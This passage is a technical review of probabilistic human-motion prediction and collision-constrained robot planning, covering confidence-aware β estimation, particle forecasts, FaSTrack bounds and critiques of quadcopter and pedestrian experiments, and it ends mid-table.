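The forward reachable set contains the steady walker by definition. In the nine-second example, the set is a disc with a radius of 9 m and about three times the area of the region that holds 95% of random walks. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues analyse the safety of confidence-aware prediction by relating it to these sets, and say its forecasts degrade gracefully when a person moves unexpectedly.

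In a 2019 talk on the work of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, Bajcsy explained how the region a robot avoids relates to the forward reachable set. The robot avoids places where its probability of hitting the person exceeds some threshold. This region grows as the threshold falls, and fills the whole forward reachable set as the threshold approaches zero. At any threshold above zero, the robot avoids only part of that set, and its confidence in the model determines which part.

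The exponential formula never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so every place the person could reach with the listed actions has some probability, however large β is. β changes only how the probability is spread over those places. A robot with a threshold of zero would therefore behave the same at β = 0.05 as at β = 10.

If a person's listed goal is 10 m straight ahead, the predicted probability that they take four steps to the right is less than one in a billion billion at β = 10 and 0.4% at β = 0. Falling confidence greatly raises the path's predicted probability, but a robot with a practical threshold, such as disregarding any path below 1%, would still disregard it.

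Bansal and colleagues point out that a sequence of moderately likely actions can lead to a place that is very unlikely overall. At β = 0, each step of the walk to the right is as probable as any other, and the destination looks unlikely only because the step probabilities are multiplied together. Bansal and colleagues avoid multiplying probabilities by excluding unlikely actions and treating all the remaining ones as equally possible.

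So a low β gives a wider forecast than a high one, but not a worst-case forecast. The wider forecast is easy to mistake for a worst-case one in a small room, where even the random-walk forecast covers much of the floor.

### From grids to particles

Early versions of the method stored predicted occupancy on a grid. For each time step, the robot went through every cell the person might occupy, every action, every β and every goal. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues used cells 25 cm wide and looked two seconds ahead. Their unoptimised code took 0.15 seconds per person on average, and they could run the calculations for different people in parallel.

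Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number. In the room trial described below, Lu and colleagues used a grid of 418 by 195 cells, each 5 cm wide, with five values of β, up to 21 goals and 96 actions. A full calculation over six time steps could require about 4.9 billion combinations for each person. Predicting several people jointly is infeasible because, with 1,000 positions along each axis, one person needs a million cells and two people considered together need a trillion.

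A grid also limits how short the time step can be. At 1 m/s, a person covers 10 cm in a tenth of a second and may not leave a 25 cm cell, so the robot has to round the movement up or down, and the errors accumulate. Fisac and colleagues suggested on their project page that sampling in continuous space would be a natural next step.

Lu and colleagues do this with particles, each of which is one imagined future of the person. The method works as follows:

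1. Create 8,192 copies of the person at the present position.
2. Draw a goal and a value of β for each copy from the robot's current belief.
3. For each copy, calculate the probabilities of the 96 actions, pick one at random according to them, and move the copy accordingly.
4. Blur the resulting cloud of positions slightly and count it onto a grid, which gives the predicted occupancy for that moment.
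5. Go back to the third step, starting from the unblurred positions, until the forecast is long enough.

If the belief assigns 70% probability to one door, about 70% of the particles head there, and particles with a low β wander. The cloud can therefore split into several branches without the designer specifying its shape. The grid is needed only for the output, so rounding errors do not build up from step to step. The blur fills gaps between particles, and Lu and colleagues found that it improved the forecasts considerably. Over six steps, the particles require about 4.7 million action values, roughly a thousandth as many as the full grid calculation.

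A particle forecast may miss rare futures. In the example with four headings and β at zero, a cloud of 8,192 particles would include a path of nine straight steps in a given direction in only about one of every 32 forecasts. A threshold near zero is therefore no longer guaranteed to recover the whole forward reachable set, because places that no particle reaches have zero probability, apart from any added by the blur.

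Particles are well suited to a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that carries out the same calculation on many pieces of data at once. Lu and colleagues wrote the method in JAX, a Python library that can compile code for such chips, and timed it for one person with ten goals:

| Version | 2 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python on an ordinary processor (CPU) | 0.130 s | 1.242 s | 2.493 s |
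| Compiled code on the CPU | 0.050 s | 0.139 s | 0.229 s |
| Uncompiled code on the GPU | 2.826 s | 3.022 s | 3.253 s |
| Compiled code on the GPU | 0.007 s | 0.007 s | 0.008 s |

Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up, which compares the last row with the first at ten steps. The compiled GPU code is about 29 times faster than compiled code on the same CPU. Most of the remaining difference comes from comparing compiled code with plain Python. Without compilation, the GPU is the slowest of the four. The timings leave out compilation, which is fair because it happens only once. All four rows are for particle methods, not the old grid method, which Lu and colleagues expect would be even slower than their plain Python version.

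The gain looks smaller in other comparisons. The grid forecasts of Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues took about 19 times as long as the 0.008 seconds here, but on different hardware, with coarser cells and a horizon of only two seconds. Yin and colleagues needed 1.67 milliseconds per update on a desktop CPU alone, using 300 samples instead of 8,192. A robot that can manage with a few hundred samples may not need special hardware, although it will miss even more rare futures.

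Fast prediction is useful. If a person walking at 1.42 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s approach each other, the distance between them shrinks by 24 cm in a tenth of a second. Compiled CPU code already takes longer than that to predict six steps for one person. In 0.008 seconds, the distance shrinks by about 2 cm.

### Up to five people in a room

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that patrolled a series of points in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room. A fixed camera tracked the people, who walked to randomly assigned places. The robot did not know which place each person had been assigned. It looked three seconds ahead, in six half-second steps.

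In one run, five people walked around the room while the robot considered 21 possible goals. It searched for a complete path to its destination ten times a second and averaged 0.7 m/s. The forecasts for all five people together ran at 11 Hz, just fast enough to keep up. If the search found no collision-free path within a tenth of a second, the robot kept following its previous path, which might no longer be safe.

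The other run had two people and eight goals. The robot used a local controller, which tries many random variations of the next few seconds of commands and favours those that score best. It received forecasts 45 times a second, updated its plan 30 times a second and reached its maximum speed of 1.1 m/s. It could react to changes in the forecasts much faster than in the run with five people. In one sequence, a person reached a goal and set off again, and the forecast at first lay between two possible destinations. The robot adjusted its path slightly, then largely kept to it when the person turned towards one of them.

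The forecasts tend to fill the free space because the room is small. Someone walking at 1.42 m/s can cover 4.3 m in three seconds, and a disc of that radius has an area of 57 m², more than the room's 52 m². Even if the person walked at that speed with random headings, the region holding 95% of the outcomes would be about half the size of the room. Several people whose motion the robot predicts poorly therefore leave it almost no free space to move through. Only the remedy for people standing still, which sets the action value of fast movements to minus infinity, makes the forecast exclude part of the forward reachable set entirely, however low β is.

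Combining the forecasts introduces an error in the other direction. For each cell, the robot keeps only the highest probability among the people present. If five people each have a 5% chance of being in a cell, the combined map shows 5%, but the chance that at least one is there is 23% if they move independently. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues combined the collision probabilities using the standard rule for independent events, which gives the higher figure.

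The robot had some near-misses with participants, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking inaccuracies and mismatches between the models and reality. They suggest adding FaSTrack, a planning method that guarantees a limit on how far the robot can stray from its planned path. This would help with the robot's own errors, but not with a wrong forecast of where a person is going. They also found that some forecasts passed through obstacles because the action value doesn't account for obstacles.

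The trial is good evidence that a robot can make these forecasts for several people quickly enough to use them. It is weak evidence about safety, because Lu and colleagues do not report how many near-misses occurred or how close they were, and did not run the same robot with a different predictor. They also do not describe any walks to places outside the goal set. People often changed their own movements in response to the robot, which may have prevented some collisions, and the model does not include these responses.

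## Planning with a limited probability of collision

The robot uses its forecast to choose a path. Fisac and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem, in which the robot looks for the cheapest path to its goal that also satisfies

P(the robot and the person collide at some moment of the plan) ≤ P_th.

The designer chooses the collision probability threshold P_th, which is 1% for the quadcopter. The threshold has to be above zero, because a robot that accepted no risk would have to avoid the whole forward reachable set. The quadcopter's planner minimizes a combination of distance flown and time taken.

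The 1% limit applies to each plan, so the risk accumulates over many plans. A robot that actually ran a 1% risk in each of 100 separate encounters would have a 63% chance of at least one collision. That may be acceptable for a light drone in a laboratory, but a machine that passes hundreds of people a day would need a far lower threshold.

A collision can happen because the person goes somewhere unexpected or because the robot strays from its planned path. Fisac and colleagues assign probabilities to where the person might go and set a worst-case limit on how far the robot can stray.

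### Keeping the robot close to its plan

A robot can search for paths quickly only if it uses a simple model of its own movement. The planner treats the quadcopter as a point that can change velocity instantly. The real quadcopter has to tilt before accelerating sideways, and wind pushes it about, so it overshoots corners. Many designers add a margin around every obstacle to allow for this, but a margin chosen by rule of thumb does not guarantee safety, as Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) point out in *FaSTrack*.

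The FaSTrack method calculates the margin instead. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, introduced it by describing the flight as a chase, in which the real robot pursues the planned position. They let the planned position make any movement the planner could ever ask for, as if it were trying to escape, and let the wind blow as unhelpfully as its assumed limits allow. If r is the state of the robot relative to the planned position, including its velocity and tilt, they calculate

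V(r) = the largest distance that ever opens up between the two, starting from r, if the robot responds as well as it can.

The tracking error bound is the set of relative states where V is smallest. A robot that starts in this set can always stay there, because V is the largest distance over the whole future, and the largest distance over the remaining part cannot be greater. Tracking is only easier if the planner's motion or the wind is less adverse than the worst case.

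The chase depends on relative positions, not on the path or the room, so the designer can solve it before the flight. Herbert and colleagues solve it using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes V on a grid by solving a differential equation. They store V and its slopes in look-up tables, and the slopes give the robot's best response to any deviation. In flight, the robot needs that response only near the edge of the bound. Elsewhere it can use any controller, such as one that saves energy.

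The example is a simulated quadcopter whose planner moves at up to 0.5 m/s in each direction, in wind of up to 0.1 m/s. The bound is a box that extends 0.81 m from the planned position in every direction. The quadcopter crossed a 24 m course of fixed obstacles, which its sensor could detect only within 2 m. It stayed inside the box throughout, and the box never touched an obstacle. Each round of planning and control took about 25 milliseconds.

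A box that size would be a serious handicap in the 3.66 m room. Added to the 0.3 m square around the person, it would make the robot keep a 1.92 m square clear of people, more than a quarter of the floor. A slower planner allows a smaller bound because the planned position cannot move away from the robot as easily, and the quadcopter of Fisac and colleagues plans at half the speed. If the robot cannot keep up with its planner, no fixed bound exists. For that case, Chen and colleagues calculate a bound that grows with time, so the later parts of a plan need a wider margin.

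The bound holds if the flight model and the robot's position estimate are accurate and the wind stays within the assumed limits. In the laboratory, motion-capture cameras supplied the positions. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues call robustness to sensing errors important but leave it outside the scope of their work.

### The risk at a single moment

To combine the two kinds of uncertainty, the robot finds every position of the person that could lead to a collision from somewhere within the tracking error bound:

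H(x_R) = {x_H : a robot somewhere in x_R + E would collide with a person at x_H},

where x_R is the planned position, x_H is the person's position and E is the bound. For the quadcopter, H is a rectangle centred on the planned position, and each side is 0.3 m plus the width of the bound. If the bound reached 10 cm in each direction, H would be a square with 50 cm sides.

The robot then adds up the predicted occupancy inside H for that moment. On a grid of 25 cm cells, the square might contain four cells with probabilities of 0.3%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.1%. These total 0.8%, so the planned position passes the 1% test. If the person stepped aside and the forecast spread into the square, the total might rise to 1.4%, and the robot would reject the position. The planner builds paths as a branching tree of positions, each with its own time, so rejecting one position also removes every path that would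 have continued from it.

Fisac and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the probability of a collision at any one planned moment is at most this total. They call the proposition "true by construction". FaSTrack guarantees that the robot is inside the bound, so in any collision the person must be at a position that collides with a point in the bound. H contains all such positions by definition, so a collision at that moment cannot be more probable than the person being inside H. The total usually overestimates the collision probability, because the robot is in only one part of its bound at a time.

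A wider forecast can make this test easier to pass, because it leaves less probability in each square. Suppose the robot cannot predict where a person walking at 1 m/s will go, so it spreads its forecast evenly over the forward reachable set, a disc around the person's starting point. After two seconds, the 50 cm square contains 2% of the probability, and the robot stays away. After three seconds, the square contains only 0.9%, and every position in the disc passes the test. A low-β forecast, whose steps are nearly random, spreads more slowly, and the probability in the square at its centre takes about nine seconds to fall to 0.9%. The two-second forecasts of Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues are too short for this to happen, but a designer who lengthens the horizon should also lower the threshold.

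### The risk over a whole path

The planning problem limits the probability of a collision over the whole plan, while Proposition 1 covers each moment separately. Calculating that probability exactly requires knowing which futures bring the person into H at more than one moment. Predicted occupancy does not contain this information because it gives separate probabilities for each moment.

Fisac and colleagues use the largest single-moment probability as an approximation:

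risk of the path ≈ max over τ of P(the person is in H at τ).

The highest probability that the person is in H at any single checked moment is a lower bound on the probability that they enter H at one or more of the checked moments, because the latter includes the riskiest moment. The paper acknowledges that this bound tends to underestimate the risk.

Suppose a plan has ten moments, each with a 0.8% probability of collision. The plan passes the 1% test because the largest of these probabilities is 0.8%, but the risk over the whole path may be higher. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, eight have the person in H at each moment. The risk over the whole path is 0.8% if these are the same eight futures every time, and 8% if they are a different eight each time, since 80 futures then contain a collision. Treating the moments as independent gives 7.7%.

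The exact figure depends on how long the person stays in H:

risk of the path = (sum of the single-moment probabilities) ÷ (average number of moments spent in H, counting only futures in which the person enters it).

If the person is in H for an average of two of the ten moments in those futures, the risk is 4%, four times the threshold. The largest single-moment probability is accurate when a robot hovers near someone who might be standing still, because the same futures cause a conflict at every moment. It is much less accurate when the robot flies across the front of a spreading forecast. At 1 m/s a person crosses a 50 cm square in half a second, so with checks half a second apart, most futures add to the probability at only one or two moments.

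Adding the probabilities never underestimates the risk at the checked moments, but it can greatly overestimate it. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, measured this for a robot that strays from its path among fixed obstacles. By simulating many complete runs, they found paths with a true risk of about 1%. For those paths, adding the risks at separate points gave about 23%, and the formula for independent events gave about 20%. As the robot checks more points, the sum grows without limit and the independent formula approaches 100%, even though the true risk stays the same. The largest single-moment probability doesn't have this problem.

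*Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016), a later work on the same problem, adds that even the sum may be too low because it ignores collisions between the checked points, and gives this as a reason to simulate complete runs. The quadcopter and a person approaching head-on get about 63 cm closer in half a second, so the person could pass through a 50 cm square between two checks half a second apart. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues check every 10 cm along the robot's path, which makes this unlikely.

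*Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) favours limiting the collision probability at each position along the path, arguing that summing or multiplying probabilities across positions is overly conservative. This is a reasonable way to compare paths, but the probability of a collision over the whole path can still exceed 1% even if it stays below 1% at every position.

De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, measured the difference for a simulated robot among pedestrians. Its plans covered 20 moments over four seconds. They gave the planners the true probabilities of the pedestrians' movements, so any error came from the way a planner limited its risk. Most of the planners limited the risk separately for each moment and each pedestrian. The planner that de Groot and colleagues propose draws 1,237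 complete futures of all the pedestrians and looks for a path that avoids nearly all of them, which limits the risk of the whole plan directly. The table gives the highest risk of any whole plan:

| Limit used by the planner | 4 pedestrians | 8 pedestrians | 8 pedestrians who may turn and cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per moment and pedestrian | 12.7% | 23.1% | 33.5% |
| 0.25% per moment and pedestrian | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
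| 0.03% per moment and pedestrian | not tested | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 5% for the whole plan | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

With four pedestrians, limiting the collision risk to 5% at each moment let the risk over the whole plan reach two and a half times that figure. This is well below the twentyfold excess possible in theory, but too large to ignore. Dividing the 5% among the 20 moments gives a limit of 0.25% per moment, and the highest whole-plan risk was then only a seventh of the 5% allowed. With eight pedestrians, such caution slowed the robot. It took 11.8 seconds on average with the 5% limit per moment, 15.6 seconds with the whole-plan limit, and 18.3 seconds with the 0.03% limit per moment, which is the only one of the per-moment limits that guarantees 5% for the whole plan.

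Each particle in the forecasts of Lu and colleagues is a complete possible future, so the robot could do a similar calculation by counting the particles that ever enter H. Instead, it converts the particles into a separate grid for each moment, which discards the link between a particle's positions at different moments.

### How far replanning helps

Fisac and colleagues reply that the robot never has to follow a whole plan. It makes a new one whenever the forecast changes, so it can correct an underestimated risk before a collision. In the example with ten moments, the 8% is the risk of flying the entire path without looking at the person again. If the person turns towards the robot at the third moment, the robot can replan the remaining seven. The actual risk should therefore be lower than 8%, perhaps much lower. De Groot and colleagues likewise think replanning explains why the per-moment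 limits hardly affected travel times with four pedestrians.

Replanning helps only while a safe plan still exists. Suppose a person turns and walks straight at the quadcopter, whose region H is the 50 cm square. The quadcopter must move 25 cm to the side, which takes a second at 0.25 m/s. Even if it backs away at the same time, it can keep the person out of the square only if they were at least a metre away when they turned. The quadcopters of Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues also needed 50 to 300 milliseconds to replan, during which a person can walk up to another 30 cm.

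This failure occurred in simulations by de Groot and colleagues. When pedestrians could turn and cross, there were eight collisions with a 5% limit on the risk at each moment, six with a 0.25% limit and none with a 0.03% limit. The planner that limited the risk of the whole plan had three. Collisions happened when a pedestrian began to cross towards the robot and the forecast changed so much between two rounds of planning that no acceptable plan remained, so the robot froze in the pedestrian's path. Replanning had worked as intended until then, and a more accurate estimate of the whole-path risk did not remove the problem.

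To avoid being left without an acceptable plan, a planner needs recursive feasibility, which means that if it has an acceptable plan now, it will also have one at the next round. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues list this as future work. It is difficult to achieve with a forecast that can widen suddenly, because a path that was acceptable before the person sidestepped may be unacceptable afterward. A robot could keep an escape route in reserve at every step, but the route would have to stay open for whatever the person might do next, including moves that are unlikely under the current forecast.

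### What "probabilistically safe" means

In their introduction, Fisac and colleagues write that the robot's trajectories are guaranteed to be collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability". Their own derivation supports a weaker claim, because its parts have different foundations:

| Claim | Basis | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays within the tracking error bound | Proof | A wrong flight model, stronger wind or position errors |
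| The risk at each planned moment is at most 1% | Proof, if the forecast is correct | A forecast that gives the person's real path too little probability |
| The risk of the whole path is at most 1% | Approximation | Many different futures that each cause a conflict at a different moment |

The forecast is the weakest point. The proof of Proposition 1 applies even to a bad forecast, and the 1% describes real collisions only if the predicted probabilities match what people do. Estimating β should bring them closer, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. For someone walking steadily to an unlisted door, even a forecast with β at zero gives four straight steps a probability of only 0.4%. A plan to cross that person's path at the fourth step can therefore pass every test even though the risk of collision is higher than predicted.

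Lowering the threshold makes the robot more careful but doesn't make the forecast more accurate. De Groot and colleagues say that their own guarantee is relative to the predicted probabilities. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later gave a fairer summary of the quadcopter's trajectories, describing them as collision-free with the chosen probability only to a good approximation.

### Several robots and several people

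Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues extended the system to several robots and people in a framework called SCAFFOLD. Each robot has its own tracking error bound and applies the 1% threshold, or another chosen by the designer, to the combined risk from everyone in the room. Under the rule for independent events, two people who each have a 0.6% chance of being in H give a combined risk of 1.2%, so the robot rejects a position that would pass if only one of them were there. The robot still judges a path by its riskiest moment. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) also uses the formula for independent events to combine the risks from different pedestrians, separately for each moment.

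Planning for all the robots at once would take too long. On the 1.5 m grid used in the larger simulation, one robot has about 220 possible positions, while five robots together have more than 500 billion combinations. SCAFFOLD avoids this by giving the robots a fixed order of priority:

1. The first robot plans a path around the people and fixed obstacles, and ignores the other robots.
2. It sends its path and tracking error bound to the robots below it.
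3. The second robot treats that path, widened by the bound, as a moving obstacle and plans around it as well as the people.
4. Each further robot does the same with the paths of all the robots above it.

Robots that stay within their bounds cannot collide with one another as long as every robot finds a path and the messages arrive in time. This guarantee is much stronger than the one about people, because robots can announce where they are going. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues suggest widening the bounds to allow for delayed messages. Because the order is fixed, the robot at the top never gives way to one below it, and the robot at the bottom is the most likely to run out of acceptable paths.

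In the hardware test with two quadcopters and two people, the lower-priority quadcopter waited for one person to pass when the forecasts widened, then completed its flight. The test shows that the parts work together on real hardware, but a single demonstration cannot confirm a collision risk as low as 1%. Establishing with 95% confidence that the risk per trial was below 1% would take about 300 independent trials without a collision.

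The simulation had five robots and ten pedestrians crossing a 25 by 20 m area of the Berkeley campus. All five robots reached their goals safely, the last one after 98 seconds. A robot took 0.23 seconds on average to make a plan, and its place in the planning order made no significant difference to that time. Planning time therefore stayed manageable with five robots.

The simulation is weaker evidence about safety. Its pedestrians were drawn towards their goals and pushed away from robots and other people. The robots' forecasts left out these reactions, so the simulation did test them against unmodelled behaviour, but that behaviour helped the robots because the pedestrians moved out of their way. A pedestrian who walks towards an unlisted goal without noticing the robot would be a much harder test. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues also write that encounters with unmodelled behaviour raise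 β, but in the noisy-rational formula a worse fit lowers it.

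## Tests with obstacles and goals missing from the model

Fisac and colleagues tested the quadcopter on 48 walks by 16 people, some of whom had to avoid an obstacle or walk to a goal missing from the robot's model. They recorded the walks with infrared motion-capture cameras, then replayed each one while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space to a set destination.

The tests included 16 walks in each of three settings. In the simplest, the person walked straight to a goal that was in the robot's model. In another, the person walked between the same two points but had to go around the coffee spill. In the last, the person walked in a triangle, to two goals in the model and then back to the starting point, which the model did not include as a goal.

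The quadcopter flew against each walk with β inferred from the person's movements, fixed at 0.05, and fixed at 10. The planner and its 1% threshold stayed the same, so the 144 flights tested only the forecasts. Fisac and colleagues measured how close the quadcopter came horizontally to the person and how long it took to reach its destination.

| Setting | Smallest distance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
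| Complete model | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unseen spill | Largest with inferred β | Shortest with inferred β |
| Missing third goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

They present the results as box plots, and the "several seconds" is the only difference to which their text gives a size.

The researchers had expected the low-confidence robot to be slower than the others when the model was complete, but it wasn't. The encounter may have been too short for the forecasts to make much difference. At 1 m/s, a person crosses the 3.66 m room in under four seconds, and in that time the quadcopter can move at most 0.9 m in any one direction. The quadcopter needs almost 15 seconds to cross the room, so it may do most of its flying after the person has arrived.

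The results were clearest in the spill test. With inferred β, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance, while with either fixed setting it came closer to the person. The high-confidence robot was also slower, which is surprising because it barely changes course for the person. Perhaps it held its course until the person was close, then lost time waiting or getting out of the way.

Fisac and colleagues conclude that inferring β makes flights safer and more efficient when an obstacle or a goal is missing from the model. For the missing goal, their results support only the claim about efficiency, since the distances were similar. This gap is significant because they think a robot is unlikely to know all of a person's goals.

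The missing goal was also fairly easy to detect. If the triangle had equal sides of 3 m, the direction back to the start was 60 degrees from the direction to the nearest listed goal. At β = 10, a 1 m step towards the start is about 640 times less likely than one towards the listed goal, so confidence would have fallen almost at once. A missing goal close to a listed one, or between two of them, is a harder test.

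### Why the low-confidence robot was not the safest

Over all the walks around the spill, the low-confidence robot came closer to people than the robot with inferred β, although low confidence in the forecast might be expected to keep a robot furthest away. The paper does not explain this result. In the flight that Fisac and colleagues chose as an illustration, the low-confidence robot did make a wide detour, while the high-confidence one came dangerously close and the one with inferred β moved slightly aside.

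The most likely cause is that the forecast at β = 0.05 stays centred near the person's present position, while someone walking around a spill is still heading to a known goal and soon leaves that area. In the example with four headings and a goal 10 m away, the low-confidence forecast gives four steps straight ahead a probability of only 0.5%. That is below the planner's threshold, so the robot may plan to cross where the person is about to be. With inferred β, the same four steps have a probability of about 4% just after a sidestep, and the robot stays clear.

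*A comparative evaluation of machine learning methods for robot navigation* (2020) found a similar effect in robots moving through crowds. The simplest predictor treated every grid square next to a pedestrian as occupied at the next time step. It looked the most cautious but caused the most collisions, because some pedestrians moved more than one square per step. When the researchers extended the prediction to two squares, the robot stopped moving. Like the low-β forecast, the one-square prediction covered every direction but did not extend far enough in the direction people were going.

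Longer flights could also have contributed. The smallest distance recorded can shrink but not grow as a flight goes on, and in the spill setting both robots with fixed β took longer than the one with inferred β. However, they were also several seconds slower in the setting with the missing goal, where the distances were similar, so flight time is unlikely to be the main reason.

The small room may matter too, because a wide detour can take the quadcopter towards a wall, where it has fewer ways out if the person turns towards it. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports simulations that suggest such an effect among several people. It compares a robot that kept a fixed, wide safety margin with one that adjusted its margin to the situation. Among several people, the robot with the fixed margin collided in 10.2% of 500 runs and reached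 its goal in 31.6%, while the robot with the adjusted margin collided in 3.0% and reached its goal in 84.8%. With a single person approaching head-on, the fixed margin led to no collisions in 100 runs and the adjusted margin led to two, a difference that could easily be chance. The wide margin therefore did clearly worse only among several people, whereas the quadcopter shared its room with one person.

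Chance could also explain part of the result with the spill, since one awkward encounter among only 16 walks can noticeably shift a box plot. Replaying the same walks with a threshold of 0.1% would help show whether the low-confidence robot came close because its forecast spread the probability too thinly. If so, the lower threshold should increase its distance from the person more than it does for the other two robots.

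### What the replayed walks can show

Replaying a recorded walk means that every version of the robot has to avoid the same person making the same movements. Fisac and colleagues made good use of this by comparing the flights' travel times separately for each walk, so a person who happened to block the way affected both sides of the comparison.

Recorded people cannot react to the quadcopter, which is a drawback because a real person might step aside or be startled into its path. Fisac and colleagues deliberately assume that people ignore the robot and that the robot must keep its distance. They consider this plausible for very small drones that work around people without disturbing them. The results may not carry over to a larger machine that people watch and avoid.

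The quadcopter's low speed also limits the results, because it makes early warning unusually valuable. A faster robot could correct for a bad forecast later, so it might gain less from inferring β. Lu and colleagues say that robots in earlier demonstrations of the method moved slowly because the predictions took so long to compute.

The choice of comparisons is a more serious weakness. Fisac and colleagues describe β values of 0.05 and 10 as opposite ends of a spectrum, but they tested no fixed value in between. A robot with β fixed at 1 would predict that the person will probably head for the goal, but it would still give a sidestep a reasonable probability. It might have done as well around the spill as the robot that inferred β.

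An even better comparison would be a robot that averages its forecasts over all the values of β but never updates its belief. If this robot performed just as well, the benefit would come from mixing narrow and wide forecasts rather than from watching the person, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

The test also did not include a planner that avoids the whole forward reachable set. Such a planner would probably have been very slow in this room, but it would have shown how much distance the other robots gave up to keep moving.

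Smallest distance is also an imperfect measure of safety, since passing at 1 m instead of 0.8 m doesn't change the number of collisions. The rare flights that go badly matter most, and 16 walks per setting are too few to learn much about them. Even if none of the 16 flights in a setting had a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence, far above the planner's threshold.

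Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter, a palm-sized Crazyflie 2.0, around a person in a room. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues end their later account of the method with a flight near a pedestrian. The Crazyflie flight shows that tracking, prediction, planning and control can run together in real time. But Fisac and colleagues report no distances from it and no live flights with a fixed β, so the Crazyflie flight adds little to the evidence from the replayed walks.

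### Later comparisons on pedestrian data

*Probabilistic And Optimal Human Navigational Intent Prediction* (Taherahmadi, 2022) uses the method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues as the baseline for a new predictor. Taherahmadi objects that when a person heads for a goal missing from the model, the older method spreads its forecast almost evenly and is no longer useful. The older method also ignores walking speed, even though a fast walker is more likely to be heading past the nearest goal when three possible goals lie one behind the other.

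The new predictor tracks the person's speed and heading, and replaces the fixed goal set with 50 candidate goals that can move. While the model fits well, the candidates shift slightly at random. When it fits badly, they jump to new places, so a bad fit starts a search for the real goal. Taherahmadi tested a fast version that samples possible movements and an exhaustive one that tries them all. The table gives the errors in the predicted position along the two axes of the floor:

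| Walks and time ahead | Older method | New, sampled | New, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 0.2 s | 3.2 and 3.7 cm | 2.3 and 2.3 cm | 0.8 and 0.8 cm |
| Simulated, 0.2 s | 28 and 24 cm | 38 and 37 cm | 15 and 13 cm |
| Simulated, 0.6 s | 152 and 143 cm | 85 and 86 cm | Too slow to run |

The real walks come from motion-capture recordings of people indoors, and both new versions beat the older method on them. However, a person covers only about 20 cm in 0.2 seconds, and over that time their present speed and heading matter far more than their goal. The quadcopter needs forecasts for the next few seconds.

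The results for 0.6 seconds come only from simulated walks, which Taherahmadi generated with the new predictor's own model of human movement, so the new predictor has an advantage. The older method's error also looks too large. Its two components combine to about 2.1 m, but the error should be no more than 1.9 m. In 0.6 seconds, a simulated person can walk at most 1.3 m (at 2.2 m/s) and the older method predicts 0.6 m of movement (at 1 m/s), so the error would reach 1.9 m only if the person walked in exactly the opposite direction to the forecast. Perhaps the figures add up the errors from all three time steps, or a coarse grid inflated them.

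Above all, these errors measure only how far a single predicted position is from the real one, not whether the forecast widens at the right moment. Taherahmadi reports neither coverage nor collisions, so the comparison does not test the main purpose of estimating β.

Yin and colleagues tested their related method on real pedestrians over 4.8 seconds, using five scenes from the ETH and UCY recordings. Its average error was between 34 and 46 cm, depending on the scene. For three neural predictors, they averaged the results of 20 forecasts and found average errors of 54 cm to 1.47 m. Researchers usually count only the best of the 20, and on that measure one of the three predictors had errors of 13 to 35 cm.

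The averaged comparison may overstate their method's accuracy relative to the neural predictors. The method's results varied by only about 1 cm between repetitions, which suggests that each of its forecasts was already the mean of many sampled paths, while each neural forecast was a single path. Averaging paths usually reduces the error. They did not include the 2018 method in the comparison, so the figures show only that a predictor based on goals and a coefficient like β can do well on real pedestrians.

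In simulations where targets kept switching goals, the predictor wrongly assumed that the goal never changed. Estimating the confidence coefficient β raised its accuracy only from 33% to 34%, because lower confidence did not identify the target's new goal.

Estimating the coefficient helped more on a measure that penalises a forecast for giving the target's real position too little probability, lowering the average penalty from 10.7 to 8.7. Each forecast used 300 sampled paths, and a cell that only one path reaches has a penalty of 5.7, so averages this high mean that often no path reached the real position. The wider forecasts presumably made such misses less common. But allowing the goal to change lowered the penalty to 3.9 even with a fixed coefficient, a far larger improvement than estimating the coefficient gave with the wrong model.

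## Reachable sets built from likely actions

A forecast that multiplies the probabilities of many steps can assign almost no probability to the path a person actually takes. Bansal and colleagues avoid this by using the probabilities only to sort the person's possible actions into likely and unlikely ones. The robot discards the unlikely actions, computes every place the person could reach through the likely ones, and plans around all of those places, even if the whole route to some of them is improbable.

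For a person at x, when the robot's belief is b, the likely-action set is

U(x, b) = {u : P(u | x, b) ≥ δ}, with P(u | x, b) = Σ P(u | x; g) b(g),

where the sum runs over the listed goals and δ is a threshold that the designer chooses. In their person model, headings follow a bell curve around the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees.

Suppose the person can choose among 24 headings, 15 degrees apart, and the two listed goals lie 45 degrees to the left and right. If the two goals are equally likely, the probability is 8.1% for walking straight ahead, 2.8% for turning 105 degrees to one side, and 0.15% for turning around completely. A δ of 2% therefore allows every heading up to 105 degrees on either side.

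### Position and belief together

Calculating this set once and reusing it for every step of the forecast would be simpler, but Bajcsy points out that this would again describe a person who picks a goal afresh at each step. The probabilistic method avoids this problem by averaging over complete forecasts, which isn't possible with a set of places because it has no probabilities.

The robot therefore forecasts a joint state, z = (x, b), which combines the person's position with the belief the robot would hold by then. Every imagined action moves the person and also updates the belief by Bayes' rule. If the goals are far enough away that their directions barely change, steps towards the left-hand goal have this effect:

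| Steps towards the left-hand goal | Belief in that goal | Headings allowed at δ = 2% |
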